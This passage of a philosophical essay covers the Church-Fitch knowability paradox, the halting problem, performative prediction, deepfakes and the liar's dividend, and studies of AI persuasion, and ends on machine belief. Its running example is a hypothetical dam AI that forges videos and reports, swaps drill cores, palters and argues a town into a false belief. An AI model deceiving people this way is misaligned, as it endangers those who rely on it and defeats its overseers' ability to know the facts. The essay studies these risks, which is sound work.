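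However, recovering many lost facts is not enough. Klemick notes in *Of Hopes and Hinges* that Peirce would need a reason to believe that inquiry would recover *every* lost fact, including, in Cheryl Misak's example, how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. Being unable to rule out recovering any particular fact is not such a reason. That seems right, and it is hard to see what the reason could be.

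Hoffmann adds examples from physics. An extraterrestrial may have existed too far away for any inquirer to reach, or a black hole from which no information escapes may contain a particular quantity of matter. His example of a quantum particle with an exact position and momentum is weaker, because on many interpretations of quantum mechanics no particle has both. He takes our ability to conceive of such truths as evidence that they are possible. Tim Kenyon objects that we may find them conceivable only because we already assume a conception of truth that the epistemic theorist rejects. Hoffmann replies that evidence can be fallible and still count, and that without appeals to what we can conceive, nobody could refute even the oracular theory.

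A defender can also accept the consequence. Peirce wrote in 1885 that "an unknowable reality is nonsense", and that a question that will never be settled is about nothing real. Dummett more cautiously denied that people are entitled to assume a statement is either true or false when they could once have checked it but no longer can, as with "the demolished dam had a hidden crack".

This is the closest any of these theories comes to the fear that machines could literally make truths disappear, since losing the evidence seems to eliminate the truth, or at least our right to say that there is one. But the machine's intelligence is irrelevant, because destroying the same evidence with a bulldozer would have the same effect.

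### The Church-Fitch proof

Another objection doesn't depend on lost evidence. All these theories seem committed to the knowability principle, that every truth is one that someone could know. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if this principle holds, there are no truths that nobody ever knows. He got the idea in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Alonzo Church.

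Let p be the claim that the dam has a hidden crack, and let Kp mean that someone at some time knows that p. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if ... then", and ◇ means "it is possible that". The knowability principle is that p → ◇Kp, whatever claim p stands for. The proof goes as follows.

1. p ∧ ¬Kp. Suppose that the dam has a hidden crack and nobody ever knows that it has.

2. ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 1 is a truth, so by the knowability principle someone could know it.

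3. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). To test line 2, suppose that someone does know it.

4. Kp ∧ K¬Kp. A person who knows that two things are both the case knows each of them.

5. Kp ∧ ¬Kp. Nobody can know a falsehood. So if someone knows that nobody ever knows p, then nobody ever knows p. But by line 4 someone does, which is a contradiction.

6. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 3 led to a contradiction, so it is false.

7. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). The reasoning from line 3 to line 6 used only logic and the nature of knowledge, and nothing about how the world happens to be. So line 3 is not just false but impossible.

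8. ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 7 contradicts line 2. Anyone who keeps the knowability principle must therefore give up line 1.

9. p → Kp. If the dam has a hidden crack, someone at some time knows that it has. Nothing in the proof depends on dams, so the same goes for every truth.

Nobody can discover the combined truth that the dam has a crack and nobody ever knows it, even if the crack itself is easy to find, because finding it would make the second part false.

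There are surely facts that no one will ever know, so line 9 is absurd. A machine that came to know everything would make line 9 true, but it would not save the theory. Defenders offer the knowability principle as part of an account of what truth is, so the principle should hold whether or not anyone builds such a machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong. Williamson thinks it is an embarrassment for philosophers who had overlooked a simple counterexample, not a paradox. Others are troubled even if the principle is false, because the proof appears to erase the difference between the view that people *do* know every truth and the seemingly far more modest view that they *could*.

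### Attempts to save the knowability principle

One reply uses intuitionistic logic, in which "it is not the case that not-A" does not always imply "A". The step from line 8 to line 9 needs that inference. Williamson pointed out in 1982 that intuitionists can therefore stop at the weaker conclusion that if p is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. They still cannot give an example of a truth that nobody will ever know, but Williamson suggested that it would be foolish to try.

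This weaker conclusion still implies that if nobody ever knows that the dam has a crack, then it has none. A company could then apparently rid its dam of a crack by ensuring that nobody ever found out about it. An intuitionist would reply that "nobody ever knows" is a stronger claim in her logic than in ordinary speech, because asserting it requires a demonstration that such knowledge is ruled out. David DeVidi and Graham Solomon accept the consequence as central to any epistemic theory of truth, and Dummett embraced it too. But most philosophers do not find the change of logic satisfying by itself, which is easy to understand when the claim is about a physical object like a dam.

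Another reply, from Neil Tennant, restricts the principle to what he calls Cartesian statements, those that someone could know without contradiction. "The dam has a hidden crack" is Cartesian, but line 1 is not, so the proof cannot apply the principle to it. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant answers that realists and anti-realists should be arguing about the restricted principle anyway. The interesting question is whether some truths are unknowable because of their subject matter, and the proof shows only that some are unknowable because of their logical form.

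Williamson tried to rebuild the paradox inside Tennant's limits. Let p be the claim that there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot, and let n be the number of books actually on his desk. He considers the statement "p, and if anyone ever knows p, then n is even". If p is true and nobody ever knows it, the whole statement is true, since its "if" clause is false. By Tennant's principle, someone could know the statement. Anyone who did would also know p, so n would be even in that possible situation. A number cannot be even in one possible situation and odd in another, so n is even. The same reasoning with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd. Tennant replies that one of the two statements is not Cartesian. If there are 13 books, for example, knowing the first would require 13 to be even. The two were still arguing about this in 2010.

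Dummett's 2001 restriction applies the principle only to basic statements and builds up the truth of complex ones from their parts. Line 1 is complex, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Tennant thinks this excludes too much, because people can plainly know many complex statements. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno found that the problem can return even without line 2. Suppose that whatever someone could know is true, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If the crack is knowable, then someone could know that someone knows about it. By the first assumption, someone does know about it, which again rules out an undiscovered crack.

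Dorothy Edgington replies that people in one possible situation can know about another. Suppose the company never drills and nobody ever learns of the crack. If it had drilled, its engineers could have known that, without drilling, the crack would still have been there and nobody would have known about it. Williamson objects that these merely possible engineers cannot think about our situation rather than countless others like it. Edgington later defended her view for cases in which the possible knower shares the relevant history with the actual world. The engineers fit that description well, so her reply seems more plausible for the dam than for every truth.

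### The paradox of idealisation

Florio and Murzi (2009), in *The Paradox of Idealisation*, present a different proof, aimed at the idealised knower. Most anti-realists do not require that actual people could know every truth, since some proofs are too long for any human being to take in. They say that a truth must be knowable *in principle*, by someone whose memory, perception and other abilities exceed ours by some finite amount. Florio and Murzi call such a knower an idealised agent. Let q be a truth so complex that only an idealised agent could know it, and assume that there are no idealised agents. Then this statement is true:

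q, and there are no idealised agents.

Suppose someone could know the statement. She would know q, so she would be an idealised agent. But she would also know that there are no idealised agents, and since nobody can know a falsehood, there would be none. This is a contradiction, so the statement is true and unknowable.

Unlike the Church-Fitch proof, this one creates the same difficulty for intuitionists. They can't avoid it by denying that there is any such q. Suppose a known procedure would settle a mathematical claim but is too long for anyone like us to carry out. Even intuitionists accept that either the claim or its negation is true, and whichever is true will serve as q.

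Another possible response is that ordinary people could know q if space and time had a different structure, or if people had a better language for stating the proof. Florio and Murzi answer by adding to the statement a description of the actual structure of space and time, or of the languages people actually use. Anyone who knew the longer statement would have to live in a world that fitted the description.

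If "idealised" means having greater abilities than human beings, a powerful enough AI system would be an idealised agent. Building one might therefore seem to solve the problem, because the assumption that there are no idealised agents would be false. Florio and Murzi do not discuss AI, but they consider the possibility that idealised agents exist, and their two replies apply to AI. First, if "idealised" means having greater abilities than any *actual* inquirer, no actual machine can be idealised, because it cannot have greater abilities than itself. Second, if the standard is human ability, Florio and Murzi need only the premise that there *could* have been no idealised agents while q was still true. Anti-realists think it is conceptually necessary that truth does not go beyond knowledge, so their principle must also hold in a world where nobody ever built the machine.

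Florio and Murzi conclude that anti-realists who rely on intuitionistic logic must give up either the knowability principle or the idealised knower. They leave open whether restrictions like Tennant's or replies like Edgington's could do better.

### Infinite inquiry and the role of hope

Some followers of Peirce have changed his theory instead of the logic. Dabay (2016), in *Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope*, argues that inquiry into almost any question would have to go on forever. Even if no new evidence would change the engineers' minds about the crack, each new core would make their belief better justified. Dabay reserves "knowledge" for beliefs with ideal justification, which nobody reaches while there is more evidence to collect. So he gives up the principle that every truth is knowable and says only that every truth is justifiable. Since people can have justification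 for believing a falsehood, line 5 of the Church-Fitch proof no longer follows.

On this account, the inquirer who reaches the end of inquiry is an ideal to aim at who could not exist. Dabay accepts that she would know every truth she could know, but he thinks this is harmless because it describes what inquirers aspire to. No machine could be this inquirer, however much it learned, because it would always have more evidence to gather.

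A serious drawback of Dabay's change is that the engineers would not know that the dam has a crack even with the broken core in their hands. He concedes this to the sceptic, though he allows that they could have a true belief with good, fallible justification. It is also unclear whether his change avoids the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers have constructed related paradoxes using rational belief, which does not require truth, in place of knowledge.

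Andrew Howat keeps Peirce's claim that sufficient inquiry would lead people to believe any truth, but denies that it defines truth. According to Klemick, Howat treats the claim as a "hinge proposition", Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of something so basic to our practices that we can neither support it with evidence nor seriously doubt it. An inquirer has to take the claim for granted, because there would be no point in investigating a question if the truth were out of reach. This explains why people rely on the claim, but doesn't obviously make it true. If the claim implies that every truth is knowable, the Church-Fitch proof applies to it whether we treat it as a definition or as a hinge.

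Klemick reads Peirce differently. He thinks Peirce did regard the connection between truth and eventual belief as part of the meaning of "true", and merely hoped that a particular question has a true answer in this sense. Peirce compared the inquirer to a card player with three cards left, who plays as though the other cards lie in the one way that would let her win. She has no evidence that they do, but it is reasonable for her to act on the hope. Peirce also denied that needing something to be true is a reason to believe it, remarking that he might need $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written, but that this need had never affected his balance.

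Klemick rejects the epistemic theory of truth but keeps the hope, which seems to be the best use of Peirce's idea. The engineers can investigate the dam hoping to find out whether it has a crack, without assuming that every question has a discoverable answer. They may be disappointed, but whether there is a crack does not depend on whether they find out. Hoping to answer one question also does not imply the knowability principle, so the Church-Fitch proof does not apply.

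### A limit on every computer program

Even an ideal machine, with unlimited time and memory, could not state every truth of arithmetic without also stating falsehoods. This follows from an argument about the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop ("halt") or run forever.

Let M be any program that prints statements about whole numbers and is sound, meaning that it never prints a false one. We can give every program its own number, and a program can take a number as input. A coding method that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931 lets us translate "program 7 never halts on input 7" into a statement of pure arithmetic, so M could print statements of this kind.

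Another program, D, uses M. Given any number e, D runs M and halts if M prints the statement "program e never halts on input e". If M never prints it, D runs forever. Since D is also a program, it has a number, d. The next step is to work out what happens when D runs on input d.

1. Suppose that D halts on input d. It halts only if M has printed "program d never halts on input d".

2. Program d is D, which has just halted on input d, so what M printed is false. But M is sound and prints nothing false.

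3. Therefore D never halts on input d.

4. So the statement "program d never halts on input d" is true. But M never prints it, because if it did, D would halt.

Any program that outputs no false statements of arithmetic therefore leaves out at least one true one. Faster hardware and better training do not help, because the argument does not depend on how M works. It applies to an AI system that runs on a computer, together with any data that another program could have given it.

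Gödel had reached a closely related result five years before Turing. A formal theory of arithmetic consists of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check, so a program can list its theorems. If the theory is sound, the argument above produces a truth that the theory cannot prove. Gödel's proof uses a sentence that amounts to "this theory does not prove this sentence". In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser strengthened the theorem by showing that if such a theory is merely consistent and contains some basic arithmetic, there is a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove.

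This refutes any definition of arithmetical truth as whatever one particular sound program would eventually state, but not epistemic theories in general, because the missed truth may still be knowable. Anyone who knows that M is sound can follow the four steps and learn that D never halts on input d.

Results of this kind do not establish that human minds can do something no machine can, although the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that they do. People can recognise the truth that M misses only if they know that M is sound, and for a large AI system they may have no way to know this. A second program that contained the information that M is sound could also print the missing statement, though it would then miss a different one. If some program could reproduce all of a person's sound mathematical reasoning, the same limit would apply to that person. Human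 mathematicians also sometimes assert falsehoods, so they are not sound in the way the argument requires M to be.

The argument also doesn't show that the truths M misses matter in practice. Its example is a truth about a program built to make M fail, and it has no bearing on whether a dam has a crack, which engineers can find out by drilling. The halting problem does affect some practical questions about software. No checking program can tell correctly, for every possible program that might control the dam's gates, whether it would ever open them. But the company needs an answer only for the program it uses, and engineers may well be able to prove that one safe.

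## Facts a machine can change and evidence it can destroy

Suppose that the AI system at the dam fills the crack with grout on Tuesday night. The claim that the dam has a hidden crack is then true on Monday and false on Wednesday, but it will always be true that the dam had a hidden crack on Monday. If the company sold the dam on Monday with a guarantee that the concrete was sound, it broke the guarantee, even if the repair is so good that no test can find it. If the system also erased the sensor logs and removed every trace of the grout, people might never find out about the crack, but the concrete would still have been cracked on Monday. Likewise, if the system correctly denies on Monday that there is a crack, and on Tuesday holds the reservoir so high that the concrete fractures, the denial was still true when the system made it.

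### Predictions that change their own outcome

Claims about the future are easier to influence, because people have time to react to them. Suppose the system predicts that the dam will leak within a year, so the company lowers the reservoir and the dam doesn't leak. Or suppose it predicts that the company will default on its loans, so lenders refuse further credit and the company defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, include both self-negating and self-fulfilling predictions, and note that machine learning researchers long ignored them because they treated the world as a fixed pattern to recognise.

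A simple model shows how a forecast can make itself true. Let p be the share of households that the system expects to leave the town below the dam this year. Suppose a fifth of households would leave anyway and the published forecast frightens others into leaving, so that the total share that leaves is 0.2 + 0.5p. If the system forecasts 20 percent, 30 percent leave. If its makers retrain it on that result and it forecasts 30 percent, 35 percent leave. With further retraining, the forecasts climb towards 40 percent, where the forecast matches the outcome because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable and prove under what conditions repeated retraining will reach one. A stable model is calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions, which may be quite different from past outcomes.

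Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. If 10 percent of households leave when the forecast is below 50 percent, and 90 percent leave when it is higher, then forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent would both be correct. The facts about the town don't determine which one the system should publish, and whoever chooses the forecast also chooses whether most households leave. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves predictions by finding patterns in people's behaviour, from steering, which changes the behaviour. They use "performative power" for the extent to which a platform can steer people through its predictions. A good track record does not rule out steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events and still make predictions that no feasible test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

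The system can change facts this way, but only by influencing what people do. If it never published its forecast, nobody would leave town because of it. Even publishing a forecast doesn't always make it true. In the second example, a forecast of 50 percent would be wrong whatever the system believed. A prediction can also be performative only if the outcome comes after it. When the system gives its verdict on whether the dam has a crack *now*, nothing people do in response can change the answer. They may change the answer for next year, for instance by skipping maintenance because they trusted a verdict that the dam was sound.

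### Facts that consist partly of attitudes

A banknote can buy bread because people accept it as payment, and each person accepts it because they expect others to. If an AI system convinced everyone in a country that the currency would be worthless tomorrow, shopkeepers would refuse it and it would become worthless, even though the notes had not physically changed. Defenders of objective truth have to concede that in such cases, changing what people believe changes what is true.

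A good deal of what people care about does depend on belief. House prices below the dam depend partly on whether buyers think the dam is safe, and the company's reputation consists of what people think of it. A system that spread a false rumour of a crack could halve the price of every house in the valley. It would then be true that the houses had lost half their value, even though the dam had no crack. The argument that belief alone cannot make a claim true holds for the concrete, because its condition does not depend on what anyone thinks, but it does not hold for money.

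Even so, a claim about money does not become true just because someone believes it. A traveller may think a withdrawn banknote is still good, but shops will refuse it. A system that believed a currency had collapsed would be wrong if people were still using it, and would become right only if the system, or something else, changed enough minds. Later attitudes also cannot alter earlier ones. If the houses would have sold for £300,000 in March, a market collapse in April does not change that.

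### What easy forgery does to a video

Machines can also leave the facts alone and spoil the evidence. Suppose the engineers have not yet made their report, and the company's credence that the dam has a hidden crack is 0.1. A former worker then sends in footage that seems to come from a camera lowered into an old inspection hole, and it shows a long fracture. If there is a crack, the probability that such a video would turn up is 0.8. If there is none, it is 0.01, because forging one would take a film studio. Bayes' theorem gives the credence that the company should now have:

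(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.08 / 0.089, or about 90 percent.

A few years later, anyone with a phone can make such a video in a minute. The probability that one would turn up if there were no crack has risen to 0.4:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.44, or about 18 percent.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 dams, 100 are cracked throughout two periods. In both periods, 80 of the cracked dams have a video showing a fracture. Nine of the 900 sound dams also have one in the first period, and 360 do in the second. The video is therefore weaker evidence of a crack in the second period, even if it is the same file showing the same fracture in the same dam.

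In this example, the company has reason to give the video much less weight, but not to treat it as evidence that the dam is sound, because 18 percent is still higher than 10. If forgery became so common that a sound dam was as likely to yield a video as a cracked one, the company's credence should return to 10 percent. A lower credence would require a further assumption, such as that people mainly send in these videos when there is nothing real to film.

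Detection software can restore some of the lost evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats doubts about political recordings as an inference of this kind, and considers detectors that catch 70 or 90 percent of forgeries while wrongly flagging 5 percent of genuine recordings. Suppose every video of a cracked dam is genuine and every video of a sound one is forged. The 90 percent detector would pass 76 of the 80 genuine videos and 36 of the 360 forgeries, so a video that passed would justify a credence of about 68 percent that the dam is cracked. The 70 percent detector would pass 108 forgeries, which would lower the credence to about 41 percent. The paper warns that detectors lose accuracy with each new generation of video models.

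Cameras could also attach a cryptographic signature that a forger cannot copy. A signed video would be nearly as good as the old kind, provided nobody had staged the scene. But once most authentic recordings are signed, an unsigned one becomes suspect. The former worker with an old camera would then find it harder to convince anyone than if signatures didn't exist.

### Genuine recordings that people take for fakes

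The legal scholars Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains when he can dismiss a true recording as a fabrication. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court, where a commander on video giving an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it. A dam company's lawyers could similarly insist on months of forensic work before anyone acted on the footage.

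Some experimental evidence indicates that such denials work. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in a German-language study a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated), the denial raised the average rating from 4.09 to 5.21 for one politician and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. It also raised ratings of the politicians' leadership ability by more than a point on a seven-point scale.

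The leadership result is weaker evidence than it looks. An apology admits the fault, so it may have lowered the ratings by itself, and the experiment had no comparison group that read no statement. Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The sample was small and mostly students, and the participants didn't know the politicians. Grohmann and colleagues also report that earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues found that false denials helped politicians when the evidence against them was a written report, but had inconclusive results for video. The effect on whether people thought the clip was manipulated is more relevant, and it left the average viewer between undecided and mildly suspicious of real footage.

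People mistake real videos for fakes even without a politician prompting them. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers judged videos of crisis events as real, generated or uncertain. They called 22.8 percent of the real ones generated. They recognised 68.6 percent of the fakes from openly available models, but only 40.7 percent of those from one commercial model, Seedance 2.0. If half the clips in a feed were real and half came from Seedance, more than a third of the clips that reviewers like these called generated would be real. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) did worse on real clips, judging only 64 percent of them correctly. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) also reports that realistic AI videos disrupt confidence in real ones.

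Experiments that ask people to hunt for fakes probably make them more suspicious than they are when scrolling at home, so the rates may not apply there. People can also give fakes too much weight. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had read a warning, believed it and knew that the video was fake, though the researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task affected the result. However, *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites research in which training made people better at spotting synthetic faces, and in which crowds did better when they could see a machine's assessment.

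### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

People also learn from arguments, and *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, claims that AI could undermine this way of learning too.

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than human beings.

2. Because of technical problems in training, such AI may well not be reliably truthful.

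3. If AI of this kind is widely available, people will meet many arguments that convince them of falsehoods.

4. The fact that an argument is convincing will then be a poor sign that its conclusion is true, so people will lose some of their justification for beliefs they formed through argument.

The last step describes an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence but not a reason to think the conclusion false. For example, if an engineer learns that her sensor reports cracks at random, she should ignore its report of a crack in a dam, but she has not learned that the dam is sound.

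Arguments would lose their value as evidence in the same way as the video. Suppose human experts can make a convincing case for 60 percent of true claims about dams and 15 percent of false ones. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the crack exists should raise that to about 31 percent after hearing a convincing case for it from an expert. If a machine can make a convincing case for 95 percent of both true and false claims, hearing one from it should leave her at 10 percent. This can happen even if the machine rarely lies, as long as it can argue as convincingly for false claims as for true ones.

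*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also warns of an increase in motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. A manager who would rather not drain the reservoir could ask an AI for a very persuasive argument for leaving it full.

### Persuasion and accuracy in experiments

The best evidence on the first premise comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of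 paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than members of the public did.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written in their place. The AI still finished 4.1 points ahead. But its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver.

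The number of accurate claims and the number of inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. The proportion of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's impression that the other party had been making things up. This is close to the evidence required for step 4 of the argument, at least for short text conversations about political topics.

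In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So AI persuasion can change facts as well as beliefs, because the charity received the money.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither had any remaining effect on donations. A lead of about five points over champion debaters, in text conversations with paid volunteers, is also well short of persuasive power "far exceeding" that of humans. No one has yet measured an effect as large as the first premise predicts,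 though the trend is in its favour.

An earlier and larger set of experiments is more worrying on the second premise. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and extra training for persuasiveness raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

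Neither of these studies compared arguments for true conclusions with arguments for false ones, since policy proposals are not simply true or false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and assigned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.7 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model's arguments more highly than those who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more.

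Truth had some advantages. Sixteen percent of those who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then lowered belief by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8, partly because it failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15 percent of conversations. Sometimes it started to argue for the conspiracy but ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts.

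The remaining 4.8 points are a warning that a model can mislead even with true statements. It can choose suggestive ones and leave out their context, a practice called paltering. The dam system might correctly report that the last three inspections found no visible damage, without adding that visible damage is no guide to whether the concrete is cracked inside. Some conspiracy theories are true, however, so arguing for one only approximates arguing for a falsehood.

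AI dialogue can also correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points even when researchers had it supply relevant facts and counterarguments without instructing it to persuade. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect, which was 9.1 points in that group. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoned counterargument clearly weakened it. People in these conversations were responding to reasons, not to flattery or pressure. Unfortunately, this is also consistent with the more worrying findings, because a listener who cannot check a claim responds to an invented fact much as she does to a real one.

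### How much argument can survive

An obvious reply to *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is that accepting an argument, unlike accepting testimony, does not require trusting its source. If the engineers can see that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced it. The defeater applies to the *feeling* of being convinced, and someone who has actually checked an argument has more than that feeling to support their belief.

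This works well for short arguments, but less well for a forty-page case about acoustic signatures in old concrete, where even an expert takes some premises on trust and relies partly on her sense that the argument is coherent. The listeners who could not tell true claims from false ones presumably also felt they were assessing the arguments for themselves. The reply therefore protects arguments only to the extent that people can check them.

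The engineers could instead distrust only arguments that come from machines. There is some sign that people do this. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that those who suspected AI involvement in a debate were more critical of the arguments. But the engineers may not know where an argument came from, since a colleague who makes a persuasive case over lunch may have got it from the system that morning. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that an expert's having written a text is itself evidence that the view in it deserves thought. When arguments take no effort to produce, a busy reader can no longer infer from the existence of one, even a sound one, that somebody competent found it worth making.

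Whether persuasive machines on opposite sides would cancel out, leaving the facts to decide, also depends on who runs them. *Sophistry on steroids?* argues that some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown, and that the central danger is that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments" from which everyone else draws. If the dam company, its insurer and the local newspaper all use the same system, their three convincing arguments that the dam is sound may really be the same argument.

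The argument can also be turned on itself. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is persuasive reasoning, and if people should distrust persuasive reasoning, they should distrust its conclusion. This objection is less damaging than it sounds because the predicted defeat comes in degrees and lies mostly in the future, so a reader can accept the argument now and check its steps while she still can.

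The second premise may be the best one to challenge. Costello and colleagues found that a single instruction could make a model considerably better at arguing for truths than for falsehoods. A listener needs that difference if convincing arguments are to remain evidence, but she usually cannot see which instructions the model received. Whether she has grounds to trust it anyway is a question about deference to machines, and a persuasive assurance from the model would not settle it.

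### Total deception

In the extreme case, the system controls everything that people could learn about the dam. It forges the echoes, the videos and the inspection reports. When the company drills into the dam, the system swaps the broken core for a sound one on the way to the laboratory. It answers every doubt with an argument that no engineer can fault. People receive the same evidence whether or not the concrete is cracked, so that evidence should not make them more or less confident that the dam is sound. They do not know whether it has a crack, though they may believe without any doubt that it is sound.

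If the system's report that the dam is sound happens to be true, the people relying on it still don't know that the dam is sound. They would have believed the same thing if it were cracked, so they are right only by luck.

But if the dam is cracked, it is still true that it is cracked. This is a case of deception because the people in the town believe something false, and their belief could not be false unless there were a fact about the concrete that it contradicted. Someone who holds an epistemic theory of truth might deny this because no inquirer could find the crack, but she would then have to say that nobody in the town is mistaken. The system also has to keep up the deception, because a real crack has effects. As water seeps in and widens the crack, the system must forge a new reading for each effect or prevent people from noticing it. It will also have to explain the flood if the dam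 breaks.

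## Finding what a system takes to be true from its answers and choices

A system that deceives a whole town about its dam may still have accurate beliefs about the concrete. If so, the information the town needs already exists, and the difficulty is getting it from the system. But nobody can tell whether a system is hiding its beliefs without a way to find out what they are, and some researchers deny that such systems believe anything.

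*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines three properties that developers might want in a system: being truthful, honest and undeluded. An undeluded system has only true beliefs. A system that is both honest and undeluded must also be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. A system with no beliefs that never says anything trivially has all three properties, so developers also have to make sure that their system answers questions.

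Evans and colleagues prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. One reason is that a checker can compare a statement with the world without deciding what the system believes. Enforcing honesty alone could also backfire. If training rewards a system for calling dams sound and penalises it for saying anything it does not believe, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that cracked dams are sound. A large system might also mislead people even if no part of it says anything it disbelieves, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false.

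These are good reasons, but nobody can check a statement about the hidden crack against the concrete until the reservoir is empty. Until then, the system's own opinion may be the best evidence the company has.

### What would count as a machine belief

Interpretationists think that beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version of this view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On their version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. If the system advises draining the reservoir, refuses to bet that the dam will last the winter and recommends moving the school uphill, we can predict all of this by assuming that it believes the dam is cracked.

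A single action would not be enough to show what a system believes, because advice to drain the reservoir would also fit a system that believed the dam was sound and wanted to cost the company money. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, notes that one can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. He concludes that such explanations are useful only if they assume some standard of how a rational agent would think and act. People do not fully meet any such standard either, so an interpretationist has to accept a good approximation.

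Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the system. They argue that a language model gives an observer little behaviour to interpret, since it only produces text and may not have preferences. (This described the chatbots of 2024 better than it describes systems that now work with software tools for hours at a time.) But researchers can inspect every number in a model's network, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model internally marks claims as true or false, and propose four conditions for treating such a mark as a belief.

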